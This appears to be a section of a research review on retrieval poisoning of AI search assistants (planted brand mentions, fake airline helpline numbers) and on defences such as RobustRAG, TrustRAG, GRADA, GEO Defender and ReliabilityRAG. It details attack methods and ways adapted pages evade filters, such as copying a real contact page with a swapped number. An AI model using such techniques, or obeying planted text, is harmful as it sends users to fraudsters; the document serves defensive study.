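*Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (Kriplani, 2026) tested retrieval with a much smaller change. A model added a single passing mention of an invented brand to an ordinary article, with no praise or instructions. The collection held 1,000 articles on 12 subjects, from finance to cooking. Some questions were narrow and based on a particular article, while others were broad questions about the subject. The table shows the results for brands that suited the article's subject, with GPT-5-mini writing the answers.

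| | Narrow questions | Broad questions |
|---|---|---|
| Search returned the passage naming the brand | 82.2% | 48.0% |
| Answer named the brand | 62.7% | 35.3% |
| Answer named the brand, if the search returned the passage | 75.9% | 66.8% |
| Answer recommended the brand | 45.3% | 24.6% |

Most of the difference between broad and narrow questions came from retrieval. Many articles in the collection could match a broad question about personal finance, but perhaps only one or two would match a question about a single detail. Once GPT-5-mini had the passage, it named the brand nearly as often for broad questions as for narrow ones.

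The rates would probably be lower on the open web. The collection was small, the search ignored websites' reputations, and every narrow question was guaranteed at least one closely matching article. Haohan Wang, a co-author of the CORE paper, also worked on this paper.

In 2026 a BBC reporter tested the same weakness on working chatbots by inventing a hot-dog-eating title, and the chatbots repeated the claim. A question about an invented title is an extreme case of a question with few sources, because no genuine page competes with the invented account or contradicts it, and the model's training is unlikely to have covered the subject.

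This can happen even when the subject is famous. IBTimes UK's *DuckDuckGo AI Falsely Claimed Trump Died After Internet Hoax* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's AI repeated a false story after a hoax about political figures dying of rabies. Many pages discuss Donald Trump, but news outlets have little reason to report that he hasn't died of rabies. The risk depends on how many pages address the exact question, and a fraudster can choose which question to target. For instance, many pages discuss Southwest Airlines, but far fewer explain how to correct a misspelled name on a booking.

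## Tests of defences that compare or filter retrieved text

Developers can check search results before the model uses them to answer. One group of defences uses only the text of the retrieved passages and ignores who published them. Some of these compare the passages with one another, while others look for signs of manipulation in each passage.

### Answering from each passage separately

A model usually receives all the retrieved passages at once, so a planted one can affect how it treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system in which the model answers the question separately from each passage and software then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer that comes from it.

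The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose k′ of the passages are planted. Among the answers from the genuine passages, the most common has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂. The planted passages can't change the winner if

v₁ − v₂ > k′

The attacker's best move is to give all k′ votes to the runner-up, but the runner-up still has fewer votes than the leader. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and can write anything in the planted passages.

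Say a traveller asks for Swiss's phone number and the search returns ten passages.

| Planted passages | Answers from the genuine passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 give the real number | Real number wins, 7 to 3 |
| 6 | 4 give the real number | Fake number wins, 6 to 4 |
| 3 | 2 give the real number, 5 give none | Fake number wins, 3 to 2 |
| 3 | 7 split 3–2–2 between three real numbers | Tie, 3 to 3 |

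With three planted passages and seven genuine ones that agree, the real number wins by seven votes to three. With six planted passages and four genuine ones, the fake number wins by six votes to four. Voting can't distinguish six copies of a lie from six honest pages, and Xiang and colleagues point out that a person who had only those passages couldn't either.

A fake number can also win when most of the retrieved passages are genuine. RobustRAG lets the model reply "I don't know" when a passage doesn't help, and it doesn't count those replies. Many pages about an airline don't give its phone number, so three planted passages may be enough to beat seven genuine ones. If a company has no phone line, a single planted page could supply the winning answer, unless another page says that no such line exists. Large companies have separate lines for different countries, which can split the count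 among several genuine numbers.

A plain vote suits multiple-choice questions, but in free text it would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. For short written answers, RobustRAG therefore counts keywords. It keeps those that appear in at least three answers or a fifth of the answers, whichever is fewer, and the model writes a final answer from those keywords alone. With ten answers, a keyword needs to appear in only two. In the first row of the table, the fake number would survive along with the real one, and the model would receive both without the number of passages supporting each. If five or fewer passages produced an answer, a single planted passage would be enough to keep the fake number in.

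Xiang and colleagues tested the RobustRAG defence on Google results with one planted passage in ten. They could guarantee a correct answer to about 70 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 per cent of short-answer ones, whatever the planted passage contained. Actual attacks on the short-answer questions succeeded 3 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with 37 to 97 per cent without the defence. The guarantee disappeared once five of the ten passages were planted.

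The researchers consider a small number of planted passages realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. That seems right for popular questions, but helpline fraudsters post the same phone number on many unrelated sites and target questions that few genuine pages answer. The top results for those questions may well contain more planted passages than the researchers assume.

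### Pages that are too alike, or not alike enough

TrustRAG (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is designed to remove planted passages before they can outnumber the genuine ones. An attacker who generates several passages for the same question usually gets similar text each time, so the system sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by meaning and treats a group as suspicious if its passages are unusually similar. It also checks how many words the passages in a group share, to avoid discarding genuine passages grouped with a single planted one.

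The model then writes down information from its training that is relevant to the question, compares it with the remaining passages and discards conflicting material. Finally, it answers from either that information or the passages, whichever it rates as more reliable. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions.

| Share of passages planted | No defence | RobustRAG (keywords) | TrustRAG, grouping only | TrustRAG, both steps |
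|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (one page) | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

Grouping works well against many similar planted pages but poorly against a single one, because there are no similar pages to group it with. The model's own knowledge compensates for much of this weakness. Even when every passage was planted, TrustRAG answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly, presumably from what the model had learned in training. The same model answered 70 per cent correctly with no documents.

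Phone numbers are much harder for a model to memorise than the kind of fact these questions test, so this step would probably do little for small companies. The model might also reject a company's new number because it has memorised the old one.

Grouping could still catch a batch of helpline PDFs made from one template. Zhou and colleagues varied the style and reasoning of the planted passages to test whether more varied text would get through. On another model, with every passage planted, attack success rose from 1 to 8 per cent. That is still low, but the test used both steps, so it doesn't show how much of the protection came from grouping. Grouping could also filter out genuine pages, because contact directories copy from one another and could form a tight group.

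An independent test initially found that TrustRAG did not reduce the number of false answers. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same 100 questions with and without TrustRAG, using one planted passage. TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 responses, but the false answer appeared in 20 others that hadn't contained it before, so the total stayed at 60.

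That count included every response that contained the false answer, even if only to reject it. When the researchers read the 40 changed responses, they confirmed 16 of the 20 improvements but only 6 of the 20 new failures. In most of the others, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning it. A second language model flagged 35 responses as endorsing the false answer without TrustRAG, and 11 with it. On another set of questions, whether TrustRAG ranked above or below a keyword vote adapted from RobustRAG depended on the scoring method.

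Endorsement is the better measure for most questions, but it works less well for phone numbers. Even if an answer warns that a number is fake, a traveller in a hurry might see the number and call it.

GRADA, a reranker by Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, relies on nearly the opposite clue. A planted page closely resembles the question, because its author wants the search to find it, but may have little in common with the genuine pages. GRADA links each pair of retrieved pages with a weight:

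weight = (similarity of the two pages) − 0.4 × (similarity of each page to the question, added together)

If the result is negative, the weight is zero. The system then scores pages much as Google's original PageRank did, so a page scores highly if it has strong links to other high-scoring pages.

In an invented example, two genuine pages have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.5 each to the question, so their link is 0.8 − 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.4. A planted page has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.35 to one of the genuine pages, which gives 0.35 − 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.5) = −0.21. Because this is below zero, the planted page has no link and drops down the list.

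In tests on GPT-3.5 with one planted page, GRADA cut attack success from 55.7 to 3.0 per cent on one set of questions and from 59.0 to 10.0 per cent on another. On the second set, whose questions require facts from more than one page, GRADA also reduced accuracy from 64 to 50 per cent when nothing was planted. Useful pages on different parts of a question may not resemble each other, so the reranker can wrongly treat one as planted. GRADA added about 0.05 seconds per question, compared with more than 11 seconds for RobustRAG's keyword method.

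Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that GRADA works less well when planted pages are in the majority. Several copies of a planted helpline page would raise one another's scores. If two copies had a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.9 each to the question, the link between them would have a weight of 0.95 − 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.23. A fraudster with only one page could copy the airline's real contact page and change the phone number. GRADA would probably not demote the copy, because it would resemble the genuine pages, and there would be no cluster of fakes for TrustRAG to detect.

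### Demoting manipulated rewrites

Comparing claims does not help when a manipulated page makes no false claims. A seller using GEO may keep every fact about a camera and only rearrange the page, quote experts or adopt a more authoritative tone, so a fact-checker would pass both the original and the rewrite. A filter for quotations and statistics would catch the rewrite, but it would also catch many of the best honest pages.

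Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) designed GEO Defender for this problem in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*. It combines a reranker with written guidelines for the model.

The researchers started with an existing reranker, left it unchanged and trained a small add-on to correct its scores. Each training example contained a question, an original page, a manipulated rewrite of that page and another relevant page that nobody had altered. For each page, they measured how far the add-on changed its chance of ranking first:

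correction = log(chance with the add-on ÷ chance without it)

If a rewrite's chance falls from 20 to 5 per cent, its correction is log(0.25), or about −1.4. Training pushed the rewrite's correction below those of both honest pages. The unrelated page was meant to stop the add-on from learning only the differences between particular pairs. Another training term kept the two honest pages' corrections close together so that the add-on wouldn't disturb their order.

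Five of the ten candidate pages go on to the answering model, and the written guidelines are meant for any rewrite that is still among them. Another model drafted these rules about which sources to trust by comparing answers that had relied on a rewrite with answers that hadn't. Some rules describe warning signs, and others protect honest pages that share those signs. The answering model can treat a page as normal evidence, keep it as a fallback or ignore it. Writing the rules took only 36 training examples and didn't require retraining the answering model.

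The test set had 616 cases, each with one rewritten page among ten. An attack counted as successful if the answer used that page as a source. The table gives averages for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column shows how much the answers drew on honest pages, compared with when no page had been rewritten.

| Defence | Attack success | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
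| None | 50.32% | 87.80% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 50.03% | 87.74% |
| Fixed instruction to be careful | 46.98% | 83.31% |
| GEO Defender | 6.20% | 94.12% |

Attack success was below 8 per cent for every model, and the defence also gave substantial protection against four rewriting methods that weren't in its training data. The scores behind the 94.12 per cent figure varied by model. Claude and one other model scored above 100 per cent because their defended answers used honest pages more than their original answers had. The other three models scored about 87 per cent, almost the same as without the defence. GEO Defender therefore didn't reduce attacks by making models ignore evidence in general, but it didn't increase the use of honest pages on every model.

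On GPT-5.5, the reranker alone cut attack success from 45 to 10 per cent and left the use of honest pages at 99 per cent. The guidelines alone reduced attack success by about the same amount, but use of honest pages fell to 78 per cent. Keeping a rewrite away from the model is evidently better than warning the model about it.

Citing rewritten pages less often isn't always an improvement, because a rewritten page can still be accurate and useful. Training places the rewrite below both its original and another relevant page, even if the original deserved to rank above both the rewrite and the other page. An honest shop that hired a GEO agency could end up less visible than if it had left its page alone.

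Li and colleagues did not design GEO Defender for fake helplines, where there is no honest original for the reranker to prefer. It might recognise some of the same style, such as wording that closely follows the question, but a scammer needs only one plain sentence and a phone number. Fact-checking can help more here than against a truthful rewrite, because a fake number is false, but a reliable record of the real number is hard to find.

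### Filters for suspicious wording

Some early attacks on language models used computer-generated gibberish, which a filter can detect by its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Zhang and colleagues tried three such filters on 300 forum snippets with planted text and 300 without. The planted text was more fluent, so a filter that removed awkward writing would have discarded real people's posts and kept the advertisements. Removing fluent text instead wouldn't have helped much, because given one snippet of each kind, the filters would have identified the planted one at most 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

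They also looked for traces in the finished reports. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, reports that named the invented business averaged 0.86 to 0.89 against clean reports on the same question. Clean reports on different questions within a topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80 against one another. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because two clean reports on the same question might be even more alike. But an assistant in ordinary use has no clean report to compare with, and a report with one extra recommendation looks normal, as would an answer with one wrong phone number.

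A language model can also screen each snippet for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking every result would increase model calls by 33 to 61 per cent. The judge that Nimase and colleagues tested missed many persuasive rewrites, but a simple filter for promotional phrases caught a different set of methods. Using both would catch more but also raise more false alarms. Both have little to detect in a sentence that gives only an airline's name and a phone number.

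Telling the answering model to be careful is easier but unreliable. It made little difference on average in Li and colleagues' test. In Dahal and Xiong's test, a warning about unreliable evidence made the model endorse more false answers, from 35 to 61 of 100 questions in one set and from 42 to 55 in another.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attacks that other researchers had designed before the defence existed, but a fraudster who notices that a page has stopped working can change it and try again.

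In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, which screens documents before they enter the collection, reranks what the search retrieves and then asks three models from different companies to agree on an answer. Against the PoisonedRAG attack, in which each planted text begins with the user's question, the system cut attack success from 79 to 1 per cent.

The researchers then left out the copied question and gave each planted document a plausible title, without changing the false claim. All 500 documents they tested passed the first screen. The attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time with the full system and 56 per cent with no defence. On a second set of questions, the figures were 85 and 86 per cent. Nearly all the protection had come from detecting one feature of the original attack.

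The three models added little protection because they all read the same passages. When most of those passages were planted, the models agreed on the wrong answer. Their agreement score reached 0.96 out of 1, and the attack succeeded almost every time. RobustRAG avoids this by giving the model one passage at a time. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that separating the passages matters more than using models from different companies.

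They had also expected their system to hold until half the retrieved passages were planted. On the main set of questions, it began to fail when about 21 per cent were planted. On two other sets, the figures were 25 and 56 per cent, so no single threshold applies to all questions.

Other defences have held up better. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) describes a filter based on a model's attention, the internal weights it gives to the words it reads. Attacks tailored to the filter succeeded 22 per cent of the time on average and 35 per cent at most, less often than attacks on an undefended system. They also took a long time to compute, which would deter a fraudster more than having to change a title would.

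Evading a defence can also weaken the attack. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) tests a filter that looks for contradictions between passages. An attack adapted to avoid contradictions was more likely to get through but did less harm when it did. A helpline scammer, however, might lose little by avoiding contradictions. A page could advertise an additional "24-hour rebooking desk" without contradicting the airline's official number or anything else on the genuine pages.

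### Signals in the number itself

A well-written scam helpline page is fluent, relevant and free of commands, and scammers can reword each copy so that it doesn't resemble the others. It is harder for them to vary the phone number, because every page has to lead to a line they answer. The defences above all examine the passages retrieved for one question at a time. A search company could instead search its whole index for numbers listed as the official line of several unrelated companies, as some of the reported scam numbers were.

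Such a check would have to recognise digits disguised with emojis or special characters. It would also raise false alarms, since a genuine call centre may serve several brands and a travel agency may list its own number beside many airlines. Fraudsters could evade the check by using a separate line for each company, and the extra cost would probably not stop them.

The most direct test is to compare the number with the one on the company's own website, but the assistant first has to know which website that is. It can't tell from a page's text, because an impostor can also call its page official.

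## Tests of defences that rate the source

An assistant can also weight or exclude retrieved content according to who published it, not only what it says, an approach called source trust. The idea comes from web search, where spammers exploited rankings long before assistants existed.

### Trust that spreads along links

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, started from the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A person picks a small set of trustworthy sites, called seeds, and a program spreads trust outwards from them along links:

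t = α·T·t + (1 − α)·d

Here t is the list of trust scores, T divides each site's score equally among the sites it links to, d gives a starting score only to the seeds, and α, set at 0.85, makes trust fade with distance. A site with a score of 1 that links to two others passes 0.425 to each. If it links to a hundred, each gets 0.0085. The score is divided because someone who adds many links has probably checked them less carefully.

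The researchers applied TrustRank to 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. One of them examined 1,250 candidates and kept 178 as seeds. They compared TrustRank with PageRank, which scores sites by their links but uses no information about which ones are honest. They divided each ranking into 20 groups and checked a sample of sites. Almost 20 per cent of the sites in PageRank's second-highest group were spam, while TrustRank's top five groups contained virtually none.

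TrustRank did less well further down the ranking. Over 40 per cent of the sites had no links from other sites, so they all scored zero, whether legitimate or not. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this acceptable because such sites ranked low anyway. The zero scores are a bigger problem for someone who wants the phone number of a small company with a new website.

Abused hosts break the method's assumption that one authority controls everything on a site. The researchers chose only seed sites where an identifiable authority, such as a university, government body or company, controlled the contents, and they treated all the pages under one host name as roughly a single site. When a stranger uploads a PDF to a university's server, the university no longer controls everything there, but the PDF shares the trust that other sites have given the university's own pages.

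Gyöngyi and colleagues met a mild form of this problem. They left 22 hosts of personal web pages out of their test because so many people wrote on them that no single label fitted. They noted that rating individual pages would avoid this. Page ratings would also help against a helpline PDF, which would gain trust only if a trusted page linked to it. But a university's newest genuine documents would also start with no trust, and the paper points out that spammers can post links on the message boards of good sites.

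### Weighting passages by type of source

A simpler method gives each type of source a fixed weight. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the question by its source's weight. They gave peer-reviewed research a weight of 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, user-generated content 0.40 and unknown sources 0.35.

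The researchers tested this on ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to contain false or misleading claims. The share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48 to 72 per cent. But the number of planted documents among the 50 top results fell only from 16 to 14, and on two questions it rose. The test is too small to support firm conclusions, but it was also easy for the defence, because the planted documents were accurately labelled as user-generated or AI-generated text. The researchers warn that an attacker who obtained a better label would escape the penalty.

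If the system assigns labels by domain, a PDF planted on a government site to spread a scammer's phone number gets the government label. With the paper's weights, a planted PDF with a similarity of 0.8 would score 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72. The paper has no category for a company's own website, so the system might class an airline's genuine contact page as an organisation's report (weight 0.70) or as unknown. With a similarity of 0.9, that page would score 0.63 as a report and about 0.32 as unknown, and the planted PDF would rank above it in both cases.

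The system in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines trust and similarity in a weighted average. It then includes each document's trust score in the context and tells the model to rely more on documents with high scores. A mistakenly high score could therefore both get a planted page into the context and lead the model to rely on it more.

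### Search rank as a sign of reliability

A search engine's ranking already contains some judgement about sources, and a spammer has to get past its defences to reach the top. *ReliabilityRAG*, whose filter looks for contradictions between passages, uses rank for this reason. The system works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system discards passages that don't help.
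2. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages.
4. The model answers the question from all the passages in that set together.

Suppose three genuine passages give an airline's real phone number, three planted ones give a fake, and the rest give none. Each number has a consistent set of three passages, so the tie-break selects the set containing the highest-ranked of the six. If the fraudster planted that passage, the model receives only the fake number.

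The paper proves that if attackers control at most a fifth of the passages and the contradiction checker is accurate enough, the chance that a planted passage enters the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows. With a perfect checker, the system would select exactly the genuine passages whenever they were in the majority.

To meet the accuracy condition, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two genuine answers less than 1/(2m) of the time, where m is the number of genuine passages. That is about 6 per cent for eight passages and 1.25 per cent for forty. The checker in the experiments classified 91 per cent of ordinary test pairs correctly and 70 per cent of deliberately difficult ones, so it may not meet the condition. In practice, though, randomly reversing 30 per cent of its verdicts lowered answer accuracy only from 68 to 64 per cent when the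 attack was in the top passage.

The table shows how many of 100 questions about recent events each of two models answered correctly from ten passages. The attack injected an instruction into one passage, and the researchers report similar trends for planted false statements. RobustRAG is the keyword vote from the previous section.

| Model | Defence | No attack | Attack in top passage | Attack in bottom passage |
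|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 64% | 49% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 68% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack, and it added less than half a second per question. Its answers also kept more detail than RobustRAG's, because the model writes its final answer from whole passages instead of keywords. On a biography-writing test, GPT-4o-mini scored 80 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 61 with RobustRAG.

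When there are 50 passages, the system repeatedly draws two at random, favouring those near the top, and applies the contradiction check to the resulting answers. It is about 175 times as likely to draw the first passage as the fiftieth. In a test on Mistral-7B, a planted passage reached the final selection for 61 per cent of questions when it was in first place, 12 per cent when it was in 25th and 0.8 per cent when it was in 50th.

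Rank is therefore useful only while fraudsters' pages stay near the bottom of the results. The researchers assume that higher positions are harder to poison, which is probably true for popular searches. But ZeroFox found the helpline campaign through a planted PDF that was among the first results of an ordinary search.

### Copies are not corroboration

Three websites that give the same phone number seem more reliable than one, but they are more reliable only if different people wrote them. Suppose each site has a one-in-ten chance of being false. The chance that all three are false is one in a thousand if they are independent, but still one in ten if one person wrote them all.

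Some defences depend heavily on this distinction. The system in *MIRAGE* (2026) scores a claim mainly by the number of independent sources that support it, with a smaller bonus for trusted domains:

score = ln(1 + number of supporters) + 0.5 × domain trust

The score also includes a small term for search rank, omitted here. Domain trust runs from 0.20 to 0.90. If the real number appears only on the airline's own website, and that site has the highest trust rating, the number scores 0.69 + 0.45 = 1.14. A fake number on three sites with the lowest rating scores 1.39 + 0.10 = 1.49. The designers deliberately kept domain trust from overruling agreement between sources, which is sensible if the sources are independent. If the system counts three copies by one fraudster as separate sources, the fake number ranks above the real one.

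Tang and colleagues found an example of such false agreement in the Chinese network of paid articles. A network account and the car website PCauto both called a client's bicycles the "king" of the market, and the two pages shared a 2,630-character passage. Baidu's Wenxin cited both pages in one answer. A reader would have seen two sources for the claim, though the shared passage must have had a single origin.

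One recommended defence is for assistants to group near-identical titles and copies from different sites before writing an answer, and not count the items in a group as independent evidence. This would catch some mass-produced content. One title template, for a top ten of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. However, only 14 per cent of the placements compared had a near-identical title on another account, so grouping by title would miss most of the network.

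Text is also easy to change. In September 2026, the bicycle brand's campaign largely abandoned ranked lists within days. Of its 80 placements that month, 71 took other forms, such as supposed corrections that called rankings misleading and then gave the brand's "real" position. A filter trained to recognise ranked lists would have missed most of those placements. A record of the accounts would have been more useful, because 16 of the 27 accounts that posted the new titles had posted rankings for the same brand in August.

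Tang and colleagues therefore argue that assistants should consider an account's history as well as the site that hosts it. The signs they used to find the network, such as copied titles, would count against an account. They make a good case that these signs persist when the wording changes, but they didn't test whether an assistant that used the signs would give better answers. The signs could also count against honest writers, since they matched most of the few ordinary accounts the researchers checked.

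A PDF on a hacked server may have no account history. The nearest equivalent is a change in what the site hosts. A university server that suddenly holds dozens of files about customer service at unrelated companies is suspicious, even if the university has a good reputation. ZeroFox advised administrators to watch for sharp rises in uploads, and a search engine could look for the same pattern from outside.

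### The cost of leaving sources out

An assistant could avoid judging individual accounts by ignoring every site where the public can write. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, one of the deep-research agents they had attacked. They blocked eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and reran all 176 questions. Blocking was bound to stop their attack, because they had planted text only on user-generated pages.

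The agent didn't search for replacements, so the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. Another model rated the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The paper's abstract says that blocking degrades the reports, but this drop is very small. The researchers argue that the ratings mainly reflect how well the model writes and could miss the loss of first-hand experience from forums. They may be right, but in that case it is still unknown how much blocking harms the reports.

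Blocking those eight sites would do little against fake helplines. It would exclude the YouTube descriptions in which Aurascape found scam numbers, but not Yelp reviews, Goodreads posts or PDFs on university servers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list misses other sites where the public can post, as well as compromised sites.

A stricter policy is to allow only approved sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) explains that a service can trust a curated collection, but that the collection can't cover every question. This limit may be acceptable for a public body that answers questions about its own field, but a general assistant gets questions about almost any company.

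Luo and colleagues tested a less drastic defence, which adds warnings to an answer after an AI search engine has written it. An agent first has GPT-4o look for signs of fraud in the text. It then passes the cited addresses to a detector trained on 5,000 phishing addresses and 5,000 legitimate ones. The detector uses 16 features of the address, the domain and the page's code.

The researchers applied the defence to 70 answers that had cited malicious sites without a warning. Afterwards, 12 still did so, compared with 64 when GPT-4o reviewed the text without the detector. Nearly all the improvement therefore depended on checking the addresses as well as the wording.

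The detector missed only 14 malicious addresses but wrongly flagged 368 harmless ones. For six of the seven search engines, it wrongly flagged about 55 per cent of the harmless addresses. The figures for the seventh, Grok, are inconsistent. The paper gives the overall rate as 34 per cent, but this is too low because it is a percentage of all 1,069 addresses, including the malicious ones.

In one example, a user wanted to download the messaging app LINE, and the detector flagged every address in the answer. The agent directed the user to the Google and Apple app stores instead, which worked because those stores offer the app. A small company's customer may have no such alternative, and people would soon learn to ignore warnings that appear on more than half of all harmless links. The researchers tested only answers that were already dangerous, so the results don't show how often the defence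 would spoil a safe one. They also left abused hosts out of their data, and a detector that relies partly on the address and domain might well approve a planted file on a university's server.

### Checking a number against the official website

Phone numbers allow a narrower rule than rating every source on the web, because the company that runs a support line is the authority on its number. An assistant could follow three steps:

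1. Identify the company and find its official domain in a record that doesn't depend on the pages retrieved for the question.
2. Search that domain and accept a phone number only if it appears there.
3. Otherwise, tell the user that it found no official number.

This is a proposal. None of the defences above works this way, so their results don't show how well it would do.

The first step needs an independent record because assistants can treat an impostor website as genuine. Perplexity did so when Luo and colleagues built a rival to their own test website. The record could draw on business registers or the websites that companies list in app stores, but someone would have to maintain it.

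The rule works best for a company with no phone line. Swiggy Instamart, for example, offers support only by chat, so the assistant would find no number on the official website and would say so, even if many other pages advertised one. It still should not claim that no phone line exists, since its search may have missed a page. It could link to the company's help page instead.

Small brands are harder to handle because the record may not include them. The assistant would then have to say it couldn't confirm a number, even if the brand's real website was the first search result. Filling the gaps automatically from links or search rank would bring back the weaknesses of TrustRank and ReliabilityRAG. Entries can also go out of date. If a company closes and lets its domain expire, a fraudster could register the domain and inherit its place in the record.

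A company may use a separate domain in a country such as Australia, and an assistant that accepts only the main domain would reject the Australian site. Accepting any address that contains the brand's name would let impostors in. The assistant could accept a regional domain only if the company's main official website links to it and identifies it as the company's own. This is a version of TrustRank with one seed and one step. If there is no such link, the assistant could give the main site's number and explain that it found no regional one.

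The rule would also withhold some genuine numbers. A check limited to customer service pages would have rejected the 36 per cent of numbers in Seer Interactive's audit that didn't appear there, including any genuine lines that the companies listed elsewhere. Searching the whole official domain would recover some of those genuine lines, but would also give intruders more places to plant a number.

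A hacked official website defeats the basic check because the fake number appears on the right domain. If the site has a customer forum, a scammer might only need to post the number there. The assistant could reduce both risks by accepting numbers only from contact pages that the company's home page links to, and by ignoring forum posts and uploaded files. It could also compare the contact page with older copies and hold back a number that had just changed, though this would delay genuine updates. A fake number would still get through if an intruder added it to the contact page and went unnoticed for long enough.

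## What search companies, platforms and regulators have done

Jikguard's *Scammers have infiltrated Google's AI responses* reports that Google said it had "taken action" on several fake numbers when The Washington Post asked about the false Royal Caribbean number that Alex Rivlin had called. That could mean Google removed the planted pages or blocked the phone numbers. Blocking a number would make every page that lists it useless to the fraudster, including any copies that would stay in the search results if Google removed only one page.

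Google also said it has "strong protections and policies to prevent scams from appearing in AI Overviews". Much of this protection is presumably the spam filtering for ordinary search results, and support scammers were already getting past that filtering in 2016.

Google gave a different defence in Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*. A writer at the New Zealand consumer organisation wanted to check an email claiming that malware had infected their partner's Android phone, so they searched for the sender's address. An AI Overview described the address as a legitimate source of Google's security alerts, but Google's press office quickly said it had nothing to do with the company. A spokesperson later said that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews are helpful and factual, that people can easily follow the links, and that Google learns from mistakes.

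The first claim may well be true, but there could still be a lot of fraud. More than 98 per cent of the answers in Netcraft's 2026 audit contained no known malicious link, but the rest could still reach many people. The advice to follow the links is also less helpful than it sounds, because the writer had searched Google to check something doubtful. Nothing in this case points to planted content, but the AI Overview gave the wrong answer about Google's own email address even though Google's press office knew the right one.

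Lily Ray, an SEO specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, argues in Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* that AI Overviews shouldn't appear at all when people search for information such as business phone numbers. Google could answer these searches from Google Maps or its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about companies, people and places. Ray thinks the small warning that AI can make mistakes is not enough.

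This would be simple and wouldn't require Google to recognise a planted page. However, Seer Interactive notes that Google's business profiles focus on corporate numbers, so a customer who wanted a refund might reach the head office instead. Planted pages would also remain among the ordinary links, where one of the Swiggy victims found the number he called.

David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd is more pessimistic. He told Security Boulevard that AI "can't unlearn bad data", so Google will need a new patch every time. His worry is fair for numbers a model learned in training, but a model stops getting a number from live search once the search no longer returns the page that contains it.

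OpenAI told the Post that updates take time after a planted page comes down, and Perplexity told Podqi that no service is perfectly accurate.

### The replies to the Dark Sourcery researchers

Dark Sourcery found attacks on 374 brands, and its researchers reported the findings to Google, OpenAI and some of the affected companies. The researchers described the replies to Globes. By that account, the replies were about security reports, not claims for compensation, although the newspaper's headline says the tech giants denied liability.

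Google classed reports of misleading AI-generated information as "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. This is defensible because such programmes exist for defects that an engineer can locate and repair, and nobody had broken into Google's systems. If every wrong answer earned a reward, people could also file endless claims.

But the researchers were reporting organised fraud, which is more serious than an ordinary wrong answer. Globes doesn't report whether Google passed their findings to the team that fights search spam, which it could have done without paying a bounty.

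OpenAI closed the report it received as "not reproducible", arguing that a model's responses vary from one query to the next. Engineers need to reproduce a fault to tell whether they have fixed it. The planted pages may also have disappeared before anyone at OpenAI looked.

But requiring the same answer every time would exclude almost any complaint about what a model writes. Some of the evidence also doesn't vary. If a planted page is still online, an engineer can check whether ChatGPT's search returns it without waiting for the model to repeat the number.

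Most of the companies said that nobody had breached their internal systems, so they were neither able to fix the problem nor responsible for it. They are partly right that they can't fix it, because an airline can't delete a PDF from a university's server or edit an assistant's answer. But the researchers had contacted security teams, whose job is to protect internal systems, and a customer service department might have seen the matter differently.

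A company controls its own contact page, as Seer Interactive points out. Fraudsters publish pages that pose a customer's question in the customer's words and put their own number beside it. An airline could do the same with its real number, and a company with no phone line could publish a page saying it has none. Either page would give the search something genuine to return. A company could also search for its name next to numbers it doesn't own and report what it finds to the site's owner and the search company.

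### Removing planted pages

Universities and government bodies can do more than most, because fraudsters depend on their websites. ZeroFox advised putting logins and anti-bot checks on upload pages. An office that must accept files from the public, such as comments on a planning proposal, could keep them private until an employee reviews them. It could also tell search engines not to index the upload folder, since a helpline PDF is of little use to a fraudster if it doesn't appear in search results.

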